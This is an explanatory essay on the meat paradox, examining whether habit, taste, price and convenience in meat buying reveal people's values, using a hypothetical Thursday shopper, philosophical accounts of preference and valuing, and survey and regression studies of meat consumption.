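# Habit, taste, price and convenience in meat eating, and what they show about people's values

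## What it means to ask whether meat eating shows people's values

In many countries, most people eat meat and also say that the treatment of farm animals matters to them. Psychologists call this combination the meat paradox. It raises the question of how much an observer can learn about what people care about from what they eat.

A hypothetical shopper buys a pack of chicken thighs every Thursday on her way home from work. If a pollster rings, she says that farm animals matter and that farms should treat them better. If the pollster then asks why she buys chicken, she doesn't mention animals. She says that she always cooks chicken on Thursdays, her family likes the flavour, it costs less than most of the alternatives, and dinner is ready in half an hour. Such shoppers are common. Using a survey of 2,116 Dutch adults, *Farm Animal Welfare on the Mind and Meat in the Diet* (Hajer, Borghuis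 and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 37 per cent of the population are moderately or strongly concerned about farm animals and eat meat without restriction.

Her answers fit a recurring finding in food-choice research that habit, taste, price and convenience are often better predictors of how much meat people eat than their moral attitudes are. But in the same Dutch survey, concern for animals differed strongly between diet groups, and *Personality traits and meat consumption* cites work in which omnivores' ethical beliefs strongly predicted how much meat they ate.

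Where the finding does hold, it allows two readings. Perhaps she values animals less than she says. Saying she cares is free, but she pays for the chicken, and fifty Thursday purchases a year are a lot of evidence. Or perhaps the purchases are poor evidence about her values, because routine and a short evening would have led her to buy chicken however much she cared. The choice between these readings matters to anyone acting on her behalf. A meal-planning service, for example, will send more chicken if it relies on her receipts, but might offer something else if it relies on what she told the pollster. Both readings could also be partly true.

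### The terms, applied to the shopper

A *moral attitude* is a person's stated view of whether eating or farming animals is right or wrong. Hers is that farms should treat animals better. She hasn't said that eating chicken is wrong, so she can want better barns and buy chicken without contradicting herself. Survey scales often leave out the same question. The five questions that Hajer and colleagues used cover how important farm animal welfare is, whether current protection is good enough and whether eating meat contributes to suffering, but not whether eating meat is wrong.

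An *intention* is a stated plan to eat a certain amount of meat, or less of it, in a given period. The Thursday shopper has no such plan, but many people do. *Reducing meat consumption* (Richter, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a German telephone survey, found that about half of adults either meant to eat less meat or already ate none. An observer can compare people's intentions with their behaviour. *Paths that lead astray* (Laffan, Lades and Delaney, 2023) followed 633 people in the UK who intended to cut down, over 2,777 meals. They ate meat at 27 per cent of the meals, and ate it and regretted it at 12.5 per cent of the meals. The researchers asked about regret because a general plan to cut down may not have covered every meal, such as Sunday dinner with the family.

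A *habit* is a learned tendency to repeat an action in response to a familiar cue, with little thought about the outcome. The shopper's cues might be the day, the route home and the chilled aisle.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that they belong to a person and compare options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds "total", meaning that the ranking takes in everything that bears on the matter for that person. The shopper may rate lentils higher for the animals' sake and chicken higher for flavour and price. Each of those partial judgements is an *evaluation*, and her preference is the overall ranking she reaches by combining them.

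The shopper's *revealed preference* is the preference an observer attributes to her based only on her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, so that economists could stop referring to mental states. On that definition, the shopper presents no puzzle. She bought chicken when she could have bought lentils, so she prefers chicken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have mostly not gone that far, and Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable".

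A *value* is what a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, though philosophers disagree about what the reflection has to involve. Her values may include concern for animals, feeding her children food they enjoy, and staying within the household budget. Anyone who considers only moral values will miss the last two.

Finally, a *preference learner* is a person, statistical model or AI system that infers what people want from what they do. Examples include the shopper's husband when he plans her birthday dinner, an economist studying till receipts, and the recommendation software in the supermarket's app. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which start from preferences and predict choices, from inverse models, which start from behaviour and infer needs and desires, as a preference learner does.

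### Evaluation, cost and cue

A *driver* is anything that changes how much meat a person eats, whether or not the person sees it as a reason. Drivers work in at least three ways.

Flavour enters the shopper's choice as an evaluation. She buys chicken because she thinks it tastes better. Cooking time is a deterrent. Beans take longer, and she might well choose bean stew if both dishes were ready to eat. A deterrent becomes a constraint when it is strong enough to rule the option out, as when the shop stocks no beans or somebody else is cooking. In the UK study, somebody else had sole charge of the choice at 8.4 per cent of meals. The usual shelf is a cue. She sees it and reaches for the chicken without comparing it with anything else.

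Laffan and colleagues describe similar ways a situation can lead people to eat meat they hadn't planned to: they order at their usual canteen counter, are tempted by meat at a barbecue, or eat a dinner someone else has prepared. The COM-B model, which *Consumer Behavior Concerning Meat Consumption* applies to interviews in Brazil, explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. Opportunity covers influences outside the person, and the Los Angeles interview study *Barriers and enablers to reduced meat intake and perceptions of sustainable diets* places the high price of alternatives to meat in this category. Motivation can be reflective or automatic. This split only roughly matches the one between evaluation and cue, because a craving is automatic but is still a feeling that meat would be better.

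The everyday names of the drivers don't settle how they work. Each of the four could act on the Thursday shopper in any of the three ways:

| Driver | As an evaluation | As a cost or constraint | As a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | She likes having a fixed chicken night | A new dish means finding and learning a recipe | Thursday and the usual shelf start the reach |
| Taste | She enjoys the flavour | The children refuse lentils, so she would have to cook twice | The smell of roasting chicken draws her to the counter |
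| Price | She takes pride in thrift | The budget rules out the meat substitute | A yellow discount sticker catches her eye |
| Convenience | She wants the evening free for her family | Dried beans need hours of soaking | The pack sits at the front of the shelf |

### Whether the four drivers are "non-evaluative"

Taste is non-moral, but it is still evaluative, because to like a flavour is to feel that one option is better than another in some respect. Researchers measure it accordingly. *Predictors of Eating Less Meat and More Plant-Based Food*, a Polish study, records liking for meat as a "hedonic attitude". So habit, taste, price and convenience can't all be called non-evaluative and set against moral attitudes. A critic might reply that a shopper's taste for chicken is shallow, and that she wouldn't stand by it if she thought hard about the birds. Perhaps she wouldn't, but the objection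 assumes that only the evaluations she would stand by count as her values, and that assumption needs its own argument.

Price and convenience are harder to classify. Saving three pounds on dinner influences her only because she has other uses for the money, so her response to the price does reflect how she values money and what it buys. But it needn't reflect a preference for chicken over beans as food, let alone a judgment about how much a chicken's life matters.

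Habit has the best claim to the label. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) argues that a familiar context brings the habitual response to mind directly, without the person needing a current goal. Its evidence includes a classic experiment in which rats trained at length to press a lever for food kept pressing after they no longer valued the food. In a human version, hungry participants trained to choose carrots kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms.

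Other psychologists, including Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, think that goals drive all human action, even habits. In their view, a shopper who habitually reaches for the same shelf is still pursuing a goal, perhaps to leave the store quickly. Wood and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this view, because a defender can always propose another goal that hasn't been ruled out. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

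Even on Wood's account, habits have some connection with what people want. They form when a person repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting, so a shopper's habit of buying chicken is some evidence of what they once found rewarding, though possibly years ago. A habit can also happen to serve a present goal without depending on it. For example, a driver who wants to be safe may buckle up without thinking about safety.

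An observer also can't find out why a shopper buys meat simply by asking her. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports two studies, one of them on the everyday coffee drinking of 112 US college students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' explanations emphasised the inner states. A shopper who says she buys meat for its flavour may likewise be buying it partly out of habit.

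### Noise and bias

Suppose that on reflection she would want chicken on half her Thursdays, and that she buys it on 90 per cent of them. Her purchase in week *t* can then be written as

purchase(*t*) = *p* + *b* + *e*(*t*)

where *p* is the share she would want (0.5), *b* is a constant push from shelf, clock and routine (0.4), and *e*(*t*) is whatever happens to differ from week to week: the shop sells out, a friend invites her over. The last term is *noise*, variation that carries no information about her preferences. It averages out. If the weeks are independent, a hundred Thursdays give an estimate of 90 per cent with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 2,500 Thursdays cut that error to 0.6. Neither estimate gets any closer to 50. The constant push is *bias*, a systematic gap between behaviour and preference, and more data of the same kind only measures the wrong number more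 exactly.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates the point with baseball. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider oval. A robot umpire that learned from their calls would learn the oval, and a million more calls would only make that oval more precise. The paper's other example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always kept only small bags. The pantry's records show that every bag gets eaten, so it orders bigger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

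The shopper's case is harder than baseball in one respect, because there is no rule book for what she values. The 50 per cent figure above was an assumption. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they concede that no one can hope to measure true preferences. Whether a figure is biased also depends on what it is meant to estimate. For a supermarket that only wants to know how much chicken to order, 90 per cent is the right answer and is unbiased.

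### Predicting and causing

In statistics, one thing *predicts* another if knowing the first improves a guess about the second. Hajer and colleagues say they use the word in this sense. Left-wing voting was the strongest predictor of concern for farm animals in their model, but this doesn't mean that voting for the left causes the concern.

What an observer needs to know depends on the decision. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella decision needs only a forecast, but the rain dance is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. A stock manager who uses last Thursday's sales to order for next Thursday also needs only a forecast. Someone who wants to know whether habit keeps the shopper buying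 chicken needs to know about causes, and can't get that from the shopper's purchase history. Her past purchases would predict future ones just as well if she had no habit and instead weighed the options afresh each week and always reached the same answer.

Experiments can separate causes from mere predictors, but few of those on reducing meat eating address habits or values. Among 208 such experimental studies, *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?* (Kwasny, Marth and colleagues, 2025) counts 71 that supply knowledge, 64 that change the food environment, 11 that address habits and 7 that address values. Establishing a cause also doesn't settle what a person values. If cheaper beans led the shopper to buy less chicken, price would be a cause of her chicken buying, but we still wouldn't know whether the old price of beans had kept her from what she wanted or had been part of why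 she wanted chicken.

To infer her values from her receipts, an observer therefore has to work in a certain order. The observer first decides whether to infer future choices, preferences or values, because "bias" has no definite meaning until then. The next step is to measure the drivers and how well each one predicts meat eating. The observer then tests each driver separately, starting with habit against preference, then price and convenience, then taste. These tests include choices between meals that match on price, convenience and taste. Other experiments start with people's moral views, changing them and tracking what people eat afterwards. With those results, the observer can fit a model that infers preferences from meals, and then look for cases where its inferences are wrong.

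## Deciding whether to infer choices, preferences or values

### Why a good forecast isn't enough

The imaginary smart pantry described earlier usually works well. In the full example, Kleinberg et al. suppose that it never fails to order milk and sometimes orders a new food that its owner turns out to like. The only trouble is with the Doritos, because the owner had made a deal with himself to buy only small bags, and the pantry has no record of it. He ends up unsure whether he would pay to have the pantry or to get rid of it.

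Kleinberg et al. call this an *inversion problem*. The goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that data on behaviour don't record directly, so the analyst has to work backwards from the behaviour. They compare the analyst to a submarine commander using sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the commander needs to know how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. To infer preferences from meals, the analyst similarly needs a theory of how preferences, routines and prices combine to produce a purchase. Psychology has many relevant findings, but Kleinberg et al. complain that most give only the direction of an effect, when the analyst also needs to know its size.

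They also describe a real audit, which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India) below posts by friends from the user's own group, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. Yet users valued the two groups' posts about equally when the auditors asked them directly. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. So the same people can leave different evidence depending on how much they are thinking at the time. The survey answers may not have been the true ones, though, since few people like to admit to a bias against other groups. The Thursday shopper's answers to the pollster are open to the same doubt.

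Whether the pantry has failed depends on what it was meant to infer, and economists and philosophers have proposed several targets.

### Preferences as choices, and preferences as judgements

Samuelson's revealed preference, which leaves mental states out, is the most economical of these targets. Wong, in *New theory*, quotes his claim that his new starting point produced "all the elements of the previous analysis". Samuelson had three postulates. At given prices and a given income, a shopper buys one definite basket. If all prices and her income double, she buys the same basket. And her choices don't contradict one another: if she buys basket *x* when she could have afforded a different basket *y*, she buys *y* only when she can't afford *x*. In symbols, with *p* for the prices at which she buys *x* and *p′* for those at which she buys *y*:

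if *p·x* ≥ *p·y*, then *p′·x* > *p′·y*

Suppose the Thursday shopper has £10 to spend, chicken costs £4 and a plant-based substitute costs £6. She buys the chicken. On Samuelson's approach, this reveals that she prefers chicken with £6 left over to the substitute with £4 left over. It doesn't reveal what she would buy if the prices were equal. If chicken then rises to £12 and she switches, she hasn't contradicted herself, because she can no longer afford it. The theory therefore accounts for price but not for habit. The inference is the same whether she compared every pack in the shop or walked the aisle thinking about work. The theory also leaves out cooking time unless the observer adds it to the description of the basket.

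*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two ways of defending this thin notion of preference. Choices may deserve respect as evidence of a person's real objectives, or "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". The second defence has some appeal, since it stops an observer from overruling the shopper in the name of wishes she has never acted on. But it is a view about what other people should do for her, so it can't show whether she cares about chickens.

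Hausman treats preferences as states of mind, which he calls total comparative evaluations. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes him describing preferences as "more like judgments than feelings". So the shopper can buy something she doesn't prefer, and her preference can itself be mistaken, for instance if she wrongly believes that the birds lived on the farm drawn on the label. Flavour, cost, cooking time and the birds' welfare all belong in her ranking if she thinks they matter, but routine belongs there only if she sees some good in having one.

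Hausman also denies that satisfying a preference is the same as making someone better off. A shopper who pays extra for free-range chicken may not benefit from it herself. His notion of preference is therefore more useful here than a measure of her welfare, because it can include concern for animals. But she has probably never considered everything that bears on the choice between chicken and lentils. If so, either she has no preference between them, or her preference is the conclusion she would reach after considering it all, which an observer has to guess.

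### Values in a cool moment, and values in action

Even a complete ranking of chicken above lentils wouldn't show which of the considerations behind it she endorses. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no good at all in the injury, not even some good that other things outweigh. Watson thinks such cases are rare, and that people more often value what they want but want it more strongly than they value it. This is also the more likely explanation of her preference for chicken.

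For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. Together with her beliefs, they produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivation is whatever actually moves her, which can differ from what she judges best. Watson rejects his fellow philosopher Harry Frankfurt's suggestion that a desire is truly a person's own when she has a further desire to act on it. He argues that wishing she didn't crave chicken would only be one more desire, and something would still have to give it authority over the craving.

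Watson thinks people can value the pleasure of eating as well as want it. The same wish to eat can come from hunger, from a concern for nourishment or from the pleasure of eating, and people value the appetite itself. Most of them would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and they were never hungry again. So if the shopper, thinking calmly, would include good dinners with her family in a good life, her liking for chicken reflects one of her values. But if she gives in to the smell of the rotisserie every week and wishes she didn't, she is acting on a desire that isn't one of her values.

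Upbringing also makes it harder to infer people's values. Watson says that people can acquire aversions and attachments from their culture that are as independent of their judgement as hunger is. His example is someone who recoils from divorce while seeing no reason to stay married. A feeling that dinner isn't dinner without meat could be like that, but so could the shopper's remark to the pollster. Watson observes that such attitudes are often expressed in moral language and produce guilt, so a woman brought up to say that people should be kind to animals might say it sincerely even if it isn't one of her values in his sense.

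He does offer a check. If an alleged value never inclines a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, it isn't her value. The check is easy to pass, because an inclination counts even when other inclinations outweigh it. The shopper passes if she sometimes hesitates at the shelf or pays a little more for free-range eggs. If her concern has never made any difference, the observer should start to doubt it.

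The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives calm reflection less authority than Watson does. Her best-known case, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and that he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it. Arpaly thinks he is responding to Jim as a person, which his time with Jim has taught him to do, and is not merely squeamish. He acts on this even though his own principles condemn him for it. Anyone who judged Huck by the principles he would state on calm reflection would misjudge him.

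Applied to meat, the argument can go either way. The shopper's unthinking purchases might show that chickens matter less to her than she tells the pollster. Equally, a man who says that animals exist to be eaten, yet keeps finding excuses not to buy veal, may care more than he admits. In both cases, though, the action has to respond to the thing the person supposedly cares about. Huck responds to Jim. If the shopper's children went off chicken and its price doubled, and she still picked up the same pack, it would be hard to read the purchase as an expression of thrift or love for her family. (It might still carry an evaluation she made years ago, which is a question for the later section on habit.)

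A second test comes from Arpaly's (2006) discussion of duress in *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*. When people excuse someone by saying "I would have done the same", she argues, they mean that any fairly decent person with a reasonable concern for the good would have done it in those circumstances, though only a wicked person would do it in more comfortable ones. Arpaly is writing about blame, but the comparison is just as useful for inference. If a shopper who cared about chickens, and who had the same budget, children and half-hour to cook, would also have bought the pack, then the purchase is little evidence of whether the actual buyer cares.

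Suppose that on a Thursday like hers, 90 per cent of indifferent shoppers would buy chicken and so would 80 per cent of caring ones. One purchase then multiplies the odds that she is indifferent by only 90/80, or 1.125. Fifty independent purchases would multiply them by about 360. But her purchases aren't independent, because she has the same budget, children and half-hour every Thursday. If those pressures explain the first purchase, they explain most of the rest, so a year of receipts may be little better evidence than a handful.

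Being rushed at dinner also puts much less pressure on a person than duress does. How much pressure a caring person would give in to depends on how much concern for chickens is reasonable, so people who disagree about the moral importance of chickens will disagree about that too.

### Which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel prefer not to infer what lies behind choices. They let choices guide anyone deciding on a person's behalf, but add a rule for discarding some of them. They describe a choice situation as (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is the *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that someone deciding for the chooser would ignore, such as which shelf a product is on. A person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*, written *x P\* y*, if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available in any of the situations under consideration.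 If a shopper takes chicken when chicken is at eye level and beans when beans are at eye level, she unambiguously chooses neither over the other, and Bernheim and Rangel leave the pair unranked.

A lot depends on which features count as part of the options, *X*, and which as ancillary conditions, *d*. One test they suggest is whether a feature would change if somebody else made the choice. The colour of a car wouldn't, and neither would the time beans take to cook if the shopper's husband chose the dinner and she still had to make it. By this test, flavour, price and cooking time all belong to the options. They also treat hunger as something that matters to a person's welfare, so a shopper's choice isn't suspect just because she is hungry. Eye-level placement matters only to whoever is choosing, so it is ancillary.

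The rule for discarding choices applies when a person misread her options, for example by attending to only a few of them, failing to recall facts about their consequences, or forecasting those consequences badly. To identify such cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than the choices themselves. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, they would trust the first choice. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right, though nobody infers from this that the visitors wanted to be hit.

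A *mistake*, in their sense, is a choice that a person makes in a suspect situation and that her choices in sound situations contradict. If the shopper picks up the chicken without noticing the beans beside it, the situation is suspect, but she made no mistake if she also buys chicken on the days when she reads the whole shelf. Discarding situations can add rankings but never remove them, because it leaves fewer situations in which she might have chosen the other way.

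They have doubts about simply going by what she does most often. The count depends on how the observer divides up the situations, and she may choose best in the unusual one. What she does out of habit on forty-five Thursdays needn't count for more than what she does on the five when she is paying attention. They also don't automatically go by plans she made in advance. If she plans on Sunday to have beans on Thursday but then buys chicken, one observer could say that she was free of temptation when she made the plan, and another that she had forgotten what a Thursday evening is like. Her choices alone can't settle which observer is right.

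The rule is hardest to apply to facts she knows but doesn't think about. Suppose she has read how farms raise broiler chickens but never thinks about it in the shop. One observer will call this a failure of memory and discard nearly all her chicken purchases as evidence. Another will reply that she understands her options and doesn't care much about the birds' lives. Bernheim and Rangel advise treating disputed cases as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when those cases are left out. Conclusions about meat eating might change a great deal.

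Here is how the four drivers fare on each account:

| Account | Habit | Taste | Price | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | Makes no difference to the inference | Has no separate role | Sets what she can afford | Counts only if the observer adds time to the basket |
| Hausman | Can lead her to buy what she doesn't prefer | Part of her ranking if she thinks it matters | Part of her ranking if she thinks it matters | Part of her ranking if she thinks it matters |
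| Watson | Reflects a value if she would endorse the routine | Reflects a value if she would endorse the pleasure | Reflects whatever she wants the money for | Reflects whatever she wants the time for |
| Arpaly | Shows caring only if it responds to a reason | Can show care for pleasure or for her family | Weakens the evidence if a caring shopper would also give in | Weakens the evidence if a caring shopper would also give in |
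| Bernheim and Rangel | Suspect if she overlooks other options | Part of the option | Part of the option | Cooking time is part of the option; shelf position is ancillary |

A supermarket ordering stock only needs to know what people choose, but a meal-planning service needs something closer to Hausman's preferences or Bernheim and Rangel's cleaned-up choices. A researcher who wants to claim that meat eaters do or don't value animals needs Watson's or Arpaly's account of valuing, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same shopper. The working definition of a value used so far, something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, combines the requirements of both accounts and is therefore stricter than either.

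### Whether there is a purified preference to recover

Hausman recommends correcting preferences for mistakes and distortions before using them to judge a person's welfare. He calls this *preference purification*, and many behavioural economists do something similar. It involves working out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues think the question of what the person would have chosen often has no answer.

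In some experiments, people's choices shift for no good reason. In one, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even though the snack would arrive at the same time. The two sets of choices are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was a mistake.

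Infante and colleagues argue that to call one of two inconsistent choices an error, an economist has to imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. The display might still affect him. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but that knowledge may not settle how to weigh one against the other. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye, and removing all of Joe's errors would not make his choices consistent.

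Hausman replied that no inner agent is necessary. If Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is enough evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, counters that regret depends on the setting too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake. This is a problem for studies of meat eating that rely on regret, such as the UK study of people who meant to cut down. A fuller test would also measure how often they regretted going without meat.

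Despite their objection, Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity is making a mistake, because everyone can agree on how to rank the bills. A shopper who misses a cheaper pack of the same chicken makes the same kind of mistake. Choosing between chicken and lentils is much more like choosing between cake and fruit, where people don't all agree on the ranking.

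Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification should rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how well she reasons. Beck argues that the structural notion can explain the aim of purification without assuming an inner agent. On this approach, the observer can ask which preferences would be coherent for the shopper without supposing that part of her has already worked them out.

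Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts a version of that repair, suggesting that purified preferences are best understood as the ones a person ought to have, given their underlying desires and commitments. She finds a different problem, which is that those desires and commitments may not determine a single ranking. Someone torn between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near the countryside perhaps ought to settle on a consistent ranking, but their desires may fit ranking either flat first. The shopper's desires could likewise fit preferring chicken or preferring lentils. Thoma recommends methods that allow for this, such as Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves a pair of options unranked when sound choices between them conflict.

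She worries that in practice analysts will fill the gap with their own values. She points out that writers on nudging tend to presume consumers really prefer the healthier option. The temptation is at least as strong with meat. An observer who objects to farming can treat almost any shopper's meat purchases as mistakes and conclude that she really prefers a vegetarian diet, while one who sells chicken can conclude that she is happy with what she buys.

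These objections weaken claims about preferences more than claims about values. The debate is mostly about a person's own welfare, and Thoma limits her examples to choices that affect only the chooser, whereas eating meat also affects animals. The shopper can definitely care about both the birds and her dinner even if no fact about her determines how much of one is worth how much of the other. An observer who finds no stable ranking of chicken and lentils hasn't shown that her concern for the birds is fake, because it may be real but have no exact strength.

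### Helping the shopper make up her mind

If the answer isn't already there, one option is to help her produce it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that AI systems should do this. They write *D*(*X*) for the decision a person makes and *D\**(*X*) for the one she would make after careful thought, with all the information she could feasibly have had. The difference is her error:

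*ε*(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D\**(*X*)

People who rely on revealed preference assume *ε* is about zero. Those who design nudges assume it has the same sign for everybody, or at least on average. Designers of ordinary recommender systems assume it averages out to zero among similar people making similar choices. The Thursday shopper's average error is the constant push of 0.4 from the earlier example. A neighbour who has given up meat to please his flatmates, but on reflection would want some, has a negative error. A campaign that nudged them both towards beans would help her but make things worse for him.

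Ludwig and colleagues call *D\** a *reflective equilibrium*. They borrow the phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the state a person reaches by adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. Ludwig and colleagues use it more loosely, applying it to everyday decisions and allowing an algorithm to do some of the person's reflecting.

Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement scheme in which workers discussed their finances with a human adviser. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28 per cent raised their savings at once, 56 per cent arranged to do so at their next pay rise and 16 per cent decided against an increase. A single default would have treated them all alike. For the shopper, an assistant might explain how the farm keeps its birds, mention that tinned beans need no soaking,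 and point out that she has bought the same pack for a year, then let her decide what should happen on Thursdays.

There is little evidence that AI can do this. In the paper's demonstrations, a language model rewrites a confusing court summons, compares two credit cards and warns about the sunk-cost fallacy. Its answers are clear and sensible, but the demonstrations don't measure whether people then chose as they would have on reflection. To test this, Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users fresh arguments and different framings. People who have reached reflective equilibrium should be less likely to change their choices.

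They call the test imperfect, and meat eating shows two of its weaknesses. A shopper with a strong enough habit would pass without reflecting, because she would ignore the new arguments and buy the chicken. Joe, whose sense of what matters changes with his surroundings, might fail no matter how long he thought.

Thoma considers a simpler approach, which is to ask people to settle their own preferences. She says this would make purification unnecessary but would be impractical on a large scale. An assistant that could talk to every shopper might remove the practical obstacle. Thoma's other reservation would remain, because a shopper can pick a rule for Thursdays just to have one, while her underlying desires stay as unsettled as before. If the conversation did change what the shopper cared about, her answer would be good evidence of her values from then on, but much weaker evidence of what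 she had valued during the previous year of eating chicken.

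## Measuring what predicts how much meat people eat

### The usual design

Questionnaires provide most of the evidence that habit and taste predict meat eating better than moral attitudes do. Researchers ask a few hundred people how much meat they eat, what they think of it, what their family and friends expect of them, whether they could easily eat less, whether they intend to, and how automatic eating meat has become. They then run a regression, which finds the weighted combination of the other answers that best predicts how much meat people say they eat.

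The questions usually come from the *theory of planned behaviour*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1985. According to the theory, people mostly do what they intend to do, provided they can. How strongly they intend to do something depends on their attitude to it (how good or bad they expect it to be), the *subjective norm* (whether people who matter to them think they should do it) and *perceived behavioural control* (how easy they think it would be).

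Huang, Antonides and Nie (2020), in *Social-Psychological Factors in Food Consumption of Rural Residents*, show how an attitude becomes a number. They asked villagers in southwest China how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that meat is healthy, nutritious, tasty and satisfying, and then how important each of those qualities was to them, also from 1 to 5. With *b* for agreement and *e* for importance, a person's attitude to eating meat is

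attitude = (*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + *b*₃*e*₃ + *b*₄*e*₄) / 4

Suppose the Thursday shopper gives taste 5 and 5, satisfaction 4 and 4, and both health and nutrition 3 and 4. Her score is (25 + 16 + 12 + 12) / 4, or about 16 out of 25. Her views on how farms treat chickens wouldn't change it, since none of the statements mentions animals. Two of the four statements are about enjoyment, so the attitude score partly measures taste, and a study built like this can't treat attitude and taste as separate predictors.

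Researchers mainly report two kinds of number. The *variance explained*, or R², is the share of the variation in people's meat intake that the regression accounts for. An R² of 30 per cent means that the predictors help in guessing how much meat someone eats but leave most of the variation unexplained. A *standardised coefficient*, written β, describes a single predictor. It is the expected difference in intake between people who are one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) apart on that predictor but alike on everything else in the regression. This difference is also measured in standard deviations. In this field, a β of 0.5 is large and one of 0.1 is small.

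For food in general, the theory of planned behaviour predicts what people intend to eat better than what they actually eat. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis covering more than 28,000 participants, reports an average correlation of 0.54 between attitude and intention, and 0.45 between intention and behaviour. Squaring the second figure gives the share of variance explained, so intentions account for about 20 per cent of the differences in what people eat. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, and researchers often add habit as another predictor.

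### Studies in which habit or liking came out on top

Zur and Klöckner (2014), in *Individual motivations for limiting meat consumption*, surveyed 210 adults in Trondheim, Norway. Meat-eating habits strongly predicted how much meat people reported eating, and people who intended to cut down reported eating less. Moral beliefs, together with attitudes and health beliefs, predicted who intended to cut down. The survey used a convenience sample, and Zur and Klöckner say some of their measures were of mediocre quality.

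In 2018, Rees and Bamberg reported a similar pattern from a longitudinal study of 227 people and a prospective study of 212. People's attitudes to eating less meat, and how easy they thought it would be, explained about 60 per cent of the variance in their intentions to cut down. But the strength of their habit correlated most strongly with how much meat they said they ate.

Their third study, an experiment with 192 people, tested *implementation intentions*, which are plans that tie an action to a situation, such as "if I'm in the canteen on Monday, I'll take the vegetarian dish". The plans helped people achieve their aim of eating less meat. Since such a plan gives no new reason to eat less meat, this suggests that people can really want to cut down and still fail to do so. The evidence isn't decisive, because making a plan might also strengthen the desire to eat less.

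The best evidence that liking meat predicts how much of it people eat comes from *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany*, by Northrope, Howell and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 399 people in each country and asked on how many days a week they ate red meat, poultry and fish. They also measured four common justifications for eating meat, which psychologists call the 4Ns: that it is *natural* (humans evolved to do it), *normal* (most people do it), *necessary* (for health) and *nice* (people enjoy it). The same regression included two moral measures, empathy and speciesism (the view that animals count for less because of their species). To measure empathy, they showed people a photograph of processed meat and asked, for example, whether they felt sorry for the slaughtered animal.

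For red meat in Australia, "nice" had a β of 0.35 and empathy had a β of −0.16. People who scored about 1.6 points higher on the seven-point "nice" scale, but the same on everything else, ate red meat roughly half a day more per week. An equal difference in empathy was associated with eating it about a quarter of a day less. For red meat in Germany, "nice" was again the best predictor (β = 0.24), and empathy was not a statistically significant predictor.

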